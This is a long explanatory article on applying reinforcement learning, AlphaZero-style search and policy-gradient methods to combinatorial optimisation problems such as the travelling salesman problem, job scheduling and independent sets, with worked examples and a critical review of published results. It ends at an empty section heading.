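# Reinforcement learning for optimisation problems outside games, and how to judge its results

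## What optimisation problems are, and what game-playing programs seemed to offer

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best choice among a finite but very large set of possibilities. Delivery companies face it when they plan routes, factories when they schedule jobs, and chip designers when they place blocks of circuitry. Mathematicians and engineers have designed methods for these problems by hand for about seventy years. Since about 2016, a growing number of researchers have instead tried reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Much of their confidence came from its success at board games. In December 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself and beat a leading program in each.

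### Routes and schedules

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits each city once and returns to the start. A particular set of cities, with the distances between them, is an instance of the problem.

In scheduling, the problem is to choose the order of work. Suppose two jobs each need a cutting machine and then a painting machine. Job A takes four hours to cut and one to paint, and job B takes one hour to cut and four to paint. If A goes first, the painting machine stands idle for the first four hours and both jobs are finished after nine hours. If B goes first, they are finished after six.

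With two jobs, one can try both orders. But ten cities already allow 181,440 different tours, and twenty allow about 6.1 × 10<sup>16</sup>. (The number of tours for n cities is (n − 1)!/2, because neither the starting city nor the direction of travel changes the length.) A computer that checked a billion tours a second would need almost two years for twenty cities and about ten million years for twenty-five.

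The number of possible orders is only part of the difficulty. Ten jobs can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, yet for two machines in a row, as in the example, a sorting rule that S. M. Johnson published in 1954 gives the best order almost at once. Nobody has found a rule that fast for three machines, where the problem is NP-hard.

Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an efficient program can check the evidence for a "yes". One example is whether a set of cities has a tour shorter than 500 kilometres, because a program can check a proposed tour by adding up its legs. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for everything in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers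 expect that none exists. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard even when the cities are points on a flat map and the distances are straight lines.

NP-hardness is about guaranteeing the best answer in the worst case, which leaves room for two kinds of classical method. An exact solver, given enough time, finds a best solution and proves that it is best. Concorde, a well-known exact solver for the travelling salesman problem, does this without checking every tour. It repeatedly splits the set of tours into groups and computes, for each group, a length that no tour in it can beat. If the best tour found so far is shorter than that length, Concorde discards the whole group. Bello, Pham and colleagues noted in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the best solvers of the time could handle instances with thousands of cities.

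A heuristic looks for a good solution without proving that it is the best. One of the simplest for the travelling salesman problem, 2-opt, removes two legs of a tour, reconnects the pieces the other way round and keeps the change if the tour gets shorter. It stops when no such exchange helps, although the tour may still be much longer than the best one. Stronger heuristics make more elaborate exchanges or have ways to continue when no exchange helps. A few guarantee the quality of their results. Christofides' method of 1976, for example, never returns a tour more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct road.

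These methods all require a lot of expert labour. Bello and colleagues pointed out that travelling-salesman heuristics need revision when the problem statement changes even slightly, and *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) makes the same point about exact and approximate algorithms. For example, the problem changes if the driver must reach some customers before noon. A program that worked out its own heuristics would save a lot of that labour.

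### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, not worked solutions. At each step the program is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may stay at zero until the end. For a tour, the state is the map and the cities visited so far, an action is the choice of the next city, and the reward on returning to the start is minus the length of the tour. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. In the formal version in *AlphaZeroES* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024), an episode is one run from a first state to a last, and its score is the sum of its rewards, with later ones discounted where the problem calls for it. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected score.

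Many systems also have a value network, which estimates the final reward from an unfinished state. When a program has built only part of a tour, for example, a decent estimate of the total length lets it compare two possible next cities without completing a tour through each.

Bello and colleagues trained a tour-building policy in a fairly direct way. Their program samples a tour π for a map s, measures its length L(π | s) and compares it with b(s), the length it expected for that map. It then changes the network's parameters θ in the direction opposite to the average of

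(L(π | s) − b(s)) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log p<sub>θ</sub>(π | s),

where p<sub>θ</sub>(π | s) is the probability that the policy gives to that tour and ∇<sub>θ</sub> is the direction in which the logarithm rises fastest. If the tour was shorter than expected, the choices that produced it become more probable; if it was longer, less. Millions of small corrections of this kind make up the training.

The main alternative is imitation, in which a network learns to copy an existing solver's solutions. Bello and colleagues found that a network trained to copy optimal tours did worse on new maps than one trained by reinforcement learning. Imitation also requires a solver that already works, and a new problem may not have one.

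### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero adds lookahead to trial and error. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which one neural network serves as both policy and value network. Given a position, the network produces p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the final result. It begins with random parameters, and training repeats four steps.

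1. From the current position the program runs 800 simulations through a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation favours moves that the policy rates as probable, that have led to good values so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position new to the tree, it takes the network's estimate v instead of playing on to the end, and that estimate enters the running average of every move on the path.
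2. The share of simulations that went through each available move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than p, because they rest on hundreds of evaluated positions and p rests on one. The program picks its move from π, then does the same for the other side.
3. The game ends, and the rules give the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. The program adjusts the network so that, for the positions of past games, p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

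The quantity that step 4 reduces is

(z − v)² − π<sup>⊤</sup> log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the policy matches the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large. The network gradually learns to produce in a single evaluation what took the search 800 simulations. The next search then starts from better guesses and improves on them again.

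Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that game programmers from the 1950s on grew up with minimax, which tries every move in case one that looks harmless leads to a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, broke with that tradition by sampling moves and deliberately leaving some out, which suits a space too large to search in full. AlphaZero's search belongs to this family.

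Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game. For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and losing none, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the match used a year-old version with poor settings and an awkward fixed time per move. The journal version, published in 2018, reported 1,000 games under conditions close to those of a computer chess championship. AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, still running on more powerful hardware than Stockfish.

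AlphaZero belongs to a series of programs in which each was given less knowledge than the one before. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which searches without being given the rules. It learns a model from the games it plays, and looks ahead by using that model to predict rewards, good moves and values. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and also learned 57 Atari video games. Learning a model matters less for routing than it may seem, because the rules of a routing problem are known exactly and take almost no computation to simulate.

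### The hope, and where it strains

Very little in the loop is specific to chess. Replacing the rules of the game with rules for building a tour, and the game's result with the tour's length, ought to let the same procedure discover short tours. Other rules and scores ought to let it discover schedules, chip layouts or faster algorithms. Nobody has to know what a good solution looks like, and only the computing budget limits the amount of practice. In its strongest form, the hope is that one loop can optimise anything that can be scored, given only the rules and the score.

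DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis told the Academy of Achievement that AlphaGo and AlphaZero can be thought of as "optimization programs" that receive a goal and find their own path through a massive space of combinations. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024), he described the common pattern as learning a model and using it to guide a search towards an objective, and called this "a very general solution". The interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists three features of a suitable problem: a huge combinatorial space, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. The travelling salesman problem has all three features.

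The lecture's chief example of this pattern is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment, so its success is not evidence for self-play or reinforcement learning.

NP-hardness is a weaker objection than it looks, because Hassabis claims only approximately optimal answers after a great deal of computation in advance. He suspects that no efficient exact method exists for such problems, and heuristics have the same limit. The "no free lunch" theorem, which Bello and colleagues cite, is a stronger objection. According to this theorem, every search algorithm performs equally well when averaged over all conceivable problems. A learned solver can therefore do better than others only where its instances share some structure, and no method can be expected to do so on "anything that can be scored".

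Optimisation problems also lack some features of board games that AlphaZero relied on. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) emphasises the lack of an opponent. A learner that always beats a much weaker player, or always loses to a much stronger one, doesn't find out which of its moves were good. Self-play avoids this by supplying an opponent that matches the learner's strength as it improves. A problem such as planning a route between cities has no such opponent.

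An optimisation problem also has no winner. AlphaZero is designed for results of +1, 0 or −1, whereas a tour is measured by its length, and a length of 7.8 may be excellent on one map and poor on another. Laterre and colleagues point out that the winner's moves in a board game were probably the better ones, because both sides played the same game, whereas a low score in a packing or routing problem may only mean that the instance was hard. There are ways to adapt AlphaZero to a single player, but each involves design decisions that chess did not require.

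AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a chess program built on decades of specialised work, so strong existing programs don't rule out a learned one doing better. In optimisation, however, an exact solver can sometimes prove that a tour is optimal, and a learned solver can then at best find an equally short one faster. Learned solvers have more room to improve on existing methods where exact solvers run out of time and heuristics are weak, or where nobody has yet built a good heuristic.

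### Many instances or one record

"Solving an optimisation problem with reinforcement learning" can refer to either of two tasks, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

A delivery company has a new set of addresses every morning. It wants a solver that trains once, on many instances of the same kind, and then produces good routes in seconds. The computation used for training is spread over every later use, and the solver is judged by its average quality on instances it did not see in training. The danger is distribution shift, where a policy trained on compact cities may do badly in the countryside.

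A mathematician or a chip designer may have just one instance and want a better solution to it than anyone has found. Bello and colleagues also tried this, using a method they called active search. The program can start from an untrained policy, keeps adjusting it on a single map, and returns the shortest tour it found. Without a training set, there is no distribution shift, but all the computation goes into one answer. *RL4CO* (2023), a benchmark for learned solvers, describes active search as often very slow because it adjusts every parameter of the network separately for each instance. A later variant adjusts only some of them.

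The two can be combined. Bello and colleagues got their best results by training on many maps and then running active search on the map to be solved. *N(CO)<sup>2</sup>* (2026) uses the same approach on a problem in which a traveller with uncertain journey times chooses which places to visit.

The aims nevertheless differ, even in the quantity that the training maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the policy's average reward, because the policy is the product. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that a search for a record needs only one success, so the policy is disposable and may fail almost every time. They therefore replaced the average reward with the logarithm of the average of e<sup>βR</sup>, where R is the reward of an attempt and a larger β gives more weight to the best attempts. They used this objective to continue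 training a language model by reinforcement learning on one problem at a time, at about $500 a run. One resulting program performed a standard graphics-chip calculation in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry.

Anyone can check such a record by running the program, regardless of how the record was found, but it can't support a claim about other instances. *Tackling Morpion Solitaire with AlphaZero-like Ranked Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports a self-play result very close to the human record on a pencil-and-paper puzzle with one fixed starting position, and presents this as a sign of promise for other hard one-player problems. The method may be promising for those problems, but a single puzzle is weak evidence of that. Among DeepMind's later systems, AlphaTensor and AlphaDev searched for record-breaking algorithms, while AlphaChip, which lays out chips,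 could train on earlier chips before working on a new one.

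## Turning an optimisation problem into a game for one player

Five nodes in a row are enough to show how the conversion works. The nodes are a, b, c, d and e, and a line joins each node to the next. The task is to choose as many nodes as possible without choosing two joined by a line. This is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard for graphs (networks of nodes and lines) in general. The best answer here is {a, c, e}.

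In the game version, the player picks one node at a time. Each pick scores one point and deletes the node and its neighbours, and the game ends when no nodes remain. A player who starts with c deletes b and d, then takes a and e, and finishes with 3 points. Starting with b instead deletes a and c, so the player can take only one of d and e and finishes with 2.

A player who picks at random opens with c a fifth of the time and then always scores 3. Two fifths of the time the player opens with b or d and always scores 2. Opening with a or e leads to 3 in two cases out of three. Random play therefore scores 3 with probability 1/5 + 2/5 × 2/3 = 7/15 and 2 with probability 8/15, so its mean score is 2.47 and its standard deviation is 0.50.

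### States, actions and reward

The designer first decides what a state has to record. In the path game the remaining graph is enough, because picking a and then c leaves the same position as picking c and then a. For a tour, *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) points out that the rest of the problem depends only on the first city, the current city and the cities still to visit, not on the order of the cities already visited.

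Davidovich, Shtern and colleagues (2026), in *Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization via Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a general rule. Two partial solutions may share a state only if exactly the same continuations complete both of them, and the designer may have to separate them further so that the score adds up step by step. Under their conditions, the best total still obtainable from a state s, written V*(s), satisfies

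V*(s) = max<sub>a</sub> [ r(s, a) + V*(s<sub>a</sub>) ],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a and s<sub>a</sub> is the state that follows. At the start of the path game V* is 3. After an opening pick of c it is 2, and after b it is 1, so c is worth 1 + 2 = 3 and b only 1 + 1 = 2. A program that knew V* could play perfectly by comparing such sums. But a travelling salesman instance has a number of states that grows exponentially with the number of cities, so in practice a neural network has to approximate V* or bypass it.

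Designers have some freedom in defining the actions. The maximum cut problem is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many lines as possible running between the groups. S2V-DQN, a reinforcement-learning system from 2017, chose a node at each step. In *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero*, Abe, Xu and colleagues (2019) instead defined an action as the choice of both a node and its group, and recorded how many neighbours each remaining node had in each group.

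The reward can arrive gradually or all at the end. In the path game, every pick earns a point. Laterre and colleagues trained a learner to pack boxes into the smallest possible container and gave no reward until the last box was in place. Gradual rewards give the learner earlier information about its choices, but they can make it short-sighted. Kool and colleagues observe that the step-by-step rewards in S2V-DQN effectively encouraged greedy behaviour. A single final reward measures exactly what the designer wants, but the learner must work out which of perhaps a hundred choices contributed to it.

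### Building a solution or improving one

The path game builds a solution piece by piece, which researchers call a constructive formulation. This approach is fast, since a tour of 100 cities takes 100 choices, and it needs no initial solution. But the player cannot undo a bad choice, so after picking b first, they cannot reach a total of 3.

In an improving formulation, the state is a complete solution and an action changes a small part of it. Suppose the program starts from {b, d}. It can't add a node, but it can swap b for a, then d for e, and then add c to reach {a, c, e}. Neither swap makes the set larger. A heuristic that accepts only immediate improvements would therefore stop at {b, d}, but a trained policy can learn which neutral moves tend to lead to a larger set later.

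Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Memory-Enhanced Improvement Heuristics for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling*, use this formulation for factory schedules in which several machines can do the same operation. In their system, MIStar, an action takes one operation out of the schedule and inserts it elsewhere, possibly on another machine. The reward for a move is

max(C<sub>best</sub> − C<sub>new</sub>, 0),

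where C is the time at which the last job finishes and C<sub>best</sub> is the shortest such time so far. The gains over a whole run add up to the difference between the starting schedule and the best one found, so maximising their sum is the same as minimising the finishing time. A separate penalty discourages the policy from returning to schedules similar to earlier ones.

Wang, Cao and colleagues argue that a complete schedule is also easier for a network to read than a partial one, which lacks the order of all the operations still to come. They compared their policy, MIStar, with a constructive policy, DANIEL, both trained by reinforcement learning. On random instances with ten jobs and five machines, the best of 100 schedules from DANIEL took 11.96% longer on average than the schedule that Google's OR-Tools found within half an hour. MIStar started from schedules that DANIEL had produced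 and reduced this excess to 5.27% after 200 moves. It took about 10 seconds per instance, compared with 0.3 for DANIEL. The experiment therefore supports constructing a schedule and then improving it at least as much as it supports replacing construction with improvement.

### Forbidden actions and the choice of network

Most problems have rules that a solution must obey, and the usual way to enforce them is masking. Before the network's scores become probabilities, the program sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. For a tour, it masks the cities already visited. In the path game, deleting the neighbours has the same effect.

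Masking works well when the current state is enough to determine which actions are allowed, but less well when an allowed action can make the rest of the problem impossible to solve. For example, a driver may be allowed to visit a nearby customer but then have no way to reach another customer by a noon deadline. Kool and colleagues say that a simple mask can't handle many practical constraints of this kind, and suggest combining the learned policy with backtracking. Another option is to allow violations and give them a very low reward, but then the policy can still return an invalid solution.

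The network should also give the same answer if the nodes are renamed or reordered. Bello's 2016 program read the cities one after another, so their order in the list could affect the result. Kool and colleagues replaced it with an attention network, which computes for each city a weighted combination of information from all the others, regardless of their order. The main computation happens once per map, and a smaller part of the network then chooses the cities one by one. For problems in which connections matter more than positions, graph networks pass information along the lines between nodes. Without labels, such a network must compute the same result for a and e in the path game, because they occupy mirror-image positions, so whatever it learns about one end also applies to the other.

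Both types can process instances of different sizes, but either may work well on one problem and badly on another. Abe and colleagues tried four graph networks with the same training method. The graph convolutional network was nearly the best on four of their five problems but by far the worst on maximum cut. On a social network with 2,252 nodes, it cut 20,002 lines, while another of the four cut 47,426.

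### Tree search without wins and losses

AlphaZero's search needs a common scale for results. At each state in the tree, the program follows the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √(Σ<sub>b</sub> N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken action a, Q(s, a) is their average result, P(s, a) is the probability the policy gives a, and c is a constant the designer sets. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. In chess Q lies between −1 and 1, so one value of c suits every position. But the size of an independent set might be 3 on one graph and 3,000 on another, and a Q in the thousands would make the bonus irrelevant. The value network has a similar problem, since its error on a large graph would outweigh every other part of the training.

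Abe and colleagues' remedy, in a system called CombOpt Zero, is to measure every result against random play. From each new state s in the tree the program plays some random games, and computes their mean μ<sub>s</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>s</sub>. For every action the network then predicts

( r(s, a) + V*(s<sub>a</sub>) − μ<sub>s</sub> ) / σ<sub>s</sub>,

which is the number of standard deviations by which the action's result exceeds the random average. To recover an ordinary score for a state, the program multiplies the highest of these predictions by σ<sub>s</sub> and adds μ<sub>s</sub>.

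At the start of the path game, a result of 3 becomes (3 − 2.47)/0.50, or about +1.07 using unrounded figures, and a result of 2 becomes about −0.94. Suppose the untrained policy gives each node probability 0.2, the constant c is 2, and four simulations have taken place. One went through node a and one through node b, both ending with 2, and the other two went through node c and ended with 3. The square root in the formula is then √4 = 2.

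| First pick | Simulations so far | Average result Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | −0.94 | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| b | 1 | −0.94 | 0.40 | −0.54 |
| c | 2 | +1.07 | 0.27 | 1.34 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The fifth simulation goes through c and reaches a state with two unconnected nodes, which are worth 2 more points. The program adds the point for c, converts the total of 3 to +1.07 and includes that value in c's average. (Random play from the later state always gives 2, so its standard deviation is zero and dividing by it needs a special rule.) If c keeps returning 3, its bonus shrinks while the bonuses for d and e grow, and the eleventh simulation tries d or e.

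With raw scores, c would have an average of 3 and the untried nodes d and e an average of 0, which is worse than any result the game allows. Their bonus would not exceed 3 until after 56 simulations. CombOpt Zero runs four simulations per available action, or 20 here, so it would never try d or e. After normalisation, an initial value of 0 means that the action is as good as random play.

Abe and colleagues trained CombOpt Zero by reinforcement learning on random graphs, mostly with 80 to 100 nodes, and tested it on 25 graphs of various kinds, some with thousands of nodes. They compared it mainly with S2V-DQN, using the same type of graph network for both systems and no search at test time. On minimum vertex cover, which asks for the fewest nodes that touch every line, CombOpt Zero did better on 11 graphs, worse on 6 and equally well on 8. On maximum cut, it did better on 18 and worse on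 6. S2V-DQN tended to do better on larger graphs of the type both had trained on, and CombOpt Zero on other types. On a tree of 1,000 nodes, for example, CombOpt Zero found the optimal cut of 999 lines, while S2V-DQN found a cut of 982.

CombOpt Zero trained for two hours with four graphics processors and 32 parallel processes, while S2V-DQN had one of each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tree search. Classical local search also remained ahead on maximum cut. The paper's main text lists results for two such heuristics on eight graphs, and CombOpt Zero beat both on only one graph, even with the best of its four networks chosen for each.

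Search at test time helped most with finding a maximum clique, the largest set of nodes that are all connected to each other. On a graph of web pages, the policy alone found a clique of 16 nodes, the same size listed in a public collection of graphs. With search, it found a clique of 30. Abe and colleagues exceeded the listed size on six of ten graphs, but the listed sizes were only lower bounds, and a dedicated clique program might have exceeded them too.

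### Competing with one's own recent results

Ranked Reward restores winning and losing. Laterre and colleagues' program keeps a list of its recent final rewards and finds the reward r<sub>α</sub> at a chosen percentile α of that list. It then replaces the reward r of a new game with

- z = +1 if r > r<sub>α</sub>, or if r = 1, the highest reward possible;
- z = −1 if r < r<sub>α</sub>;
- z = +1 or −1 at random if r = r<sub>α</sub> and r < 1.

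The value network learns to predict z, and the rest of the AlphaZero loop can stay as it is. The threshold rises as the program improves. Suppose the program plays the path game with α = 50, without knowing that 3 is the maximum. At first more than half of its results are 2, so the threshold is 2 and a result of 3 is a win. Once most results are 3, the threshold moves to 3 and a result of 2 is a loss. Because ties are decided at random, the program can't guarantee itself wins by repeating its usual result.

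Laterre and colleagues made packing problems by cutting a square or a cube into 10 to 50 pieces. The reward was C*/C, where C is the perimeter or surface area of the smallest container around the packed pieces and C* is that of the original square or cube. They trained by reinforcement learning on ten-piece problems, with 300 simulations per move, for up to two days on one graphics processor. They compared Ranked Reward with plain tree search without a network, a packing heuristic called Lego, a network trained to imitate known perfect packings, and the commercial exact solver Gurobi, which had five minutes per problem. Gurobi solved the ten-piece problems optimally but sometimes had difficulty finding any valid packing for larger ones, on which Ranked Reward did best.

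The same system trained on the raw reward is a more informative comparison. Without search at test time, raw-reward training averaged 0.807 on three-dimensional problems with ten pieces, and ranked training with α = 50 averaged 0.902. With 50 pieces, the averages were 0.762 and 0.838. In two dimensions, the advantage was small with ten pieces (0.938 for raw-reward training and 0.953 for ranked training) and absent with 50, where both averaged 0.960. Setting the threshold at the 75th percentile gave the fastest learning on ten pieces, but it did slightly worse than raw-reward training on new two-dimensional problems.

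The way the instances were made also favours the method. Every one has a perfect packing with reward 1, and Laterre and colleagues found them similar in difficulty. Ranking fails when difficulty varies, because the threshold mixes results from different instances. Suppose half the training games use the five-node path and half use a star, which has four nodes connected to a central one and a best result of 4. Random play gets 4 on the star four times out of five, so the 75th percentile is 4. The best possible result on the path is 3, so every game on it counts as a loss.

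### Competing with an earlier policy

Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, avoid this mixing by letting two players work on the same instance. In their method, play-to-plan, the players take turns, each on a separate copy of the starting state, and the better final solution wins. One player is the policy in training, which looks ahead with tree search. The other is the best earlier version of that policy, which takes its most probable action at every step. A tie counts as a win for whichever player moves first, so the second player gains nothing by copying the first. On the path, a learner that takes c, a and e beats an earlier policy that takes b and d.

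The value network compares two unfinished solutions, s for one player and s′ for the other. Its target is

V(s, s′) = E[ sgn( r(ζ) − r(ζ′) ) ],

where ζ and ζ′ are the ways in which the two policies might complete their solutions, and sgn is +1, 0 or −1 according to whether the difference is positive, zero or negative. If Q(s, s′; a) is the search's estimate of the same quantity after action a, the improved policy adds a multiple of Q(s, s′; a) − V(s, s′) to the logarithm of the action's probability and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one.

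Pirnay and colleagues prove that playing against a fixed opponent doesn't change which policies count as improvements, because subtracting the opponent's expected score lowers every action's value by the same amount. The proof applies to the difference in score, but the method keeps only the sign of that difference, so a policy that often wins narrowly and occasionally loses by a wide margin can look better than it is. The method uses the sign because the differences become small late in training and a network has trouble predicting them.

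The search is Gumbel AlphaZero, a 2022 variant of AlphaZero that works with few simulations. It samples candidate actions and repeatedly discards the weaker half. Pirnay and colleagues trained all versions from scratch by reinforcement learning, on 100,000 games for tours and 20,000 for job-shop schedules. The one-player versions used 200 simulations per move for tours and 100 for schedules, and play-to-plan used half as many. The gaps below are percentages above the optimal tour length or the best-known finishing time.

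| Method | Tours, 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities | Schedules, 15 jobs × 15 machines | 20 × 20 | 30 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One player, predicting the final score | 0.58 | 6.36 | 27.15 | 29.0 | 27.5 | 34.4 |
| One player, win or loss against an earlier policy's score | 0.83 | 5.74 | 44.43 | 17.8 | 191.9 | 222.1 |
| Play-to-plan | 0.17 | 1.55 | 3.16 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 30.6 |
| Play-to-plan, no search at test time | 0.61 | 2.15 | 4.32 | 20.3 | 23.9 | 34.6 |

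The version in the second row also compares results on the same instance, but it receives only the earlier policy's final score, whereas play-to-plan can compare the two solutions at every stage. That version's failure on large instances suggests that much of play-to-plan's benefit comes from the intermediate states. The main results come from one random seed, so bad luck may explain part of the failure, although play-to-plan also did better when Pirnay and colleagues repeated smaller experiments with four seeds. The schedules were still poor, taking 18% to 31% longer than the best known.

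In *TSS GAZ PTP*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to an opponent that becomes too weak. Only the learner searches, so after a while it wins too easily. They therefore let both players search in a second stage of training. The gaps for tours fell to 0.15%, 1.23% and 2.71%, but they also changed the network, and their comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. Their method extends to routing electric vehicles that must stop to recharge, where the number of moves varies from route to route.

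### Policy gradients with a comparison run

Most routing research used a simpler method. A program can measure the length of a finished tour exactly and with almost no computation, so it needs neither the value network nor the tree search. In 2016, Bello and colleagues trained their program with an update rule called a policy gradient, which needs only sampled tours and an expected length b(s) for each map. They used a second network to predict b(s), but such networks are hard to train well.

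Kool and colleagues compute b(s) with a frozen copy of the best policy so far. The copy builds a tour of the same map by always choosing the most probable next city, and b(s) is the length of that tour. After each round of training, the current policy replaces the frozen one if it does significantly better on 10,000 fresh maps. The method resembles self-play, as Kool and colleagues remark, with random sampling in place of tree search. It adjusts for differences in difficulty automatically, because a hard map makes both tours long, and it added only about 25% to the training time.

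Kool and colleagues trained on 128 million random maps for each problem size. When the policy took the most probable city at each step, its tours were 0.34%, 1.76% and 4.53% longer than optimal for 20, 50 and 100 cities. Measured the same way, the gap for 100 cities was 6.90% for Bello's method and 7.59% for farthest insertion, a simple classical heuristic. Sampling 1,280 tours for each map and keeping the best reduced the policy's gap to 2.26%. The sampling took an hour, while Concorde solved all 10,000 test maps of that size optimally in three minutes, but Kool and colleagues did not set out to beat Concorde. Their stronger evidence is that the method is flexible. With the same training settings, and changes only to the inputs, the mask and the objective, it also learned vehicle routing with limited loads and several problems in which the traveller chooses which places to visit.

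The comparison run has a weakness that the path game makes visible. If the frozen policy already finds 3, a sampled result of 3 earns no credit and a result of 2 earns −1. Sampled solutions seldom beat the most probable one, so nearly all the feedback is negative. Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, replaced the run with an average. Their program builds N tours of each map, each from a different starting city, and uses

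b(s) = (1/N) Σ<sub>j</sub> R(τ<sup>j</sup>),

where R(τ<sup>j</sup>) is the reward of tour j. The deviations from the average sum to zero, so every map yields both positive and negative feedback unless all N tours are equally good. A tour is a closed loop, which means that the optimal tour can start at any city, and the policy has to find it from all of them. Kwon and colleagues argue that this variety also makes the training less likely to settle on a mediocre policy.

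To solve a new map, POMO builds a tour from every starting city, repeats this on flipped and rotated copies of the map, and keeps the shortest tour. For 100 cities, the gap to the optimal length fell to 0.14%. Full training took about a week on one graphics processor, but most of the learning happened in the first day. Play-to-plan reached its 3.16% with far fewer training games, but it needed 100 simulations for each move. For routing, at least, tree search in training hasn't improved results enough to justify its extra complexity. POMO's shared average is still used, for example to train the solver described in *Cluster-Aware Attention-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pickup and Delivery Problems* (2026).

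The argument about starting points does not hold for every problem. On the path, the five openings lead at best to 3, 2, 3, 2 and 3, with an average of 2.6. A game that begins with b falls 0.6 below the average whatever the player does next, so the program penalises the second pick even when no better one was available. POMO also fixes the first pick, so it never learns to avoid b. It can still return 3, because it tries every opening and keeps the best result. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this limitation for problems in which a solution leaves some elements out. It lets the policy select a set of promising openings instead.

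### Learning from values and from preferences

Value-based training uses the equation for V*. The program looks at single steps, adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next state, and adjusts the network towards the best of these sums. S2V-DQN learned this way. One advantage is that a single step provides a training example, whereas a policy gradient needs a complete solution.

For years researchers used such methods on optimisation problems without knowing when they would work. Davidovich and colleagues give conditions under which repeated updates converge, and show that an error of ε in the estimated values causes a shortfall in the solution at most proportional to ε. In the path example, any estimate of V* with errors below 0.5 gives perfect play, because good and bad picks differ by a whole point. The result depends on an assumption about the network's approximations,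 since the updates don't converge in general. It also assumes a fixed way of sampling states, whereas practical programs change their sampling as they learn. The analysis doesn't cover policy gradients, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches is better.

Preference-based training keeps the sampled solutions of the policy-gradient method but uses them in pairs. Given two solutions of one instance, τ<sub>i</sub> and τ<sub>j</sub>, with τ<sub>i</sub> the better, the program adjusts the policy π to increase

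log σ( α [ log π(τ<sub>i</sub>) − log π(τ<sub>j</sub>) ] ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) and α is a constant. It needs to know only which solution is better, so the scale of the rewards no longer matters and the updates vary less from sample to sample. Pan and colleagues applied this to routing in 2025. The drawback, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that a difference of 0.01 counts as much as a difference of 10, although an optimisation program knows both exactly. They multiply each pair's contribution by

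1 + λ Δ / Δ̄,

where Δ is the difference in reward within the pair, Δ̄ is the average difference in the current batch and λ sets the strength of the effect.

They tested this on the orienteering problem, in which a traveller with a limited travel distance collects as many prizes as possible. All three learned policies were trained on instances with 100 places. On instances of that size, the average prize was 33.15 with POMO's training rule, 33.26 with plain preferences and 33.29 with weighted ones, compared with 33.13 for the classical heuristic Compass. On instances with 1,000 places, without further training, plain preferences collected 64% less than Compass, POMO 31% less and weighted preferences 14% less. After further training on instances of the larger size, the weighted version collected 4.8% more than Compass.

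## How much knowledge of the problem a general method still uses

POMO trains only on random maps and tour lengths, but it relies on two facts about tours that its designers supplied: a tour can start at any city, and rotating or flipping the map does not change the tour's length. Most learned solvers contain facts like these. One can find them by following an instance through the program, from input to final answer, and noting what a person would have to change at each step for a different problem.

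Some of these items only define the problem, such as the rule that a tour visits each city once. Every method, learned or classical, needs such rules. Other items are advice on finding good solutions, for example that good tours rarely go directly between distant cities. Learning is supposed to replace such advice, so using it weakens a method's claim to be general more than using the rules does.

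### Where the knowledge enters

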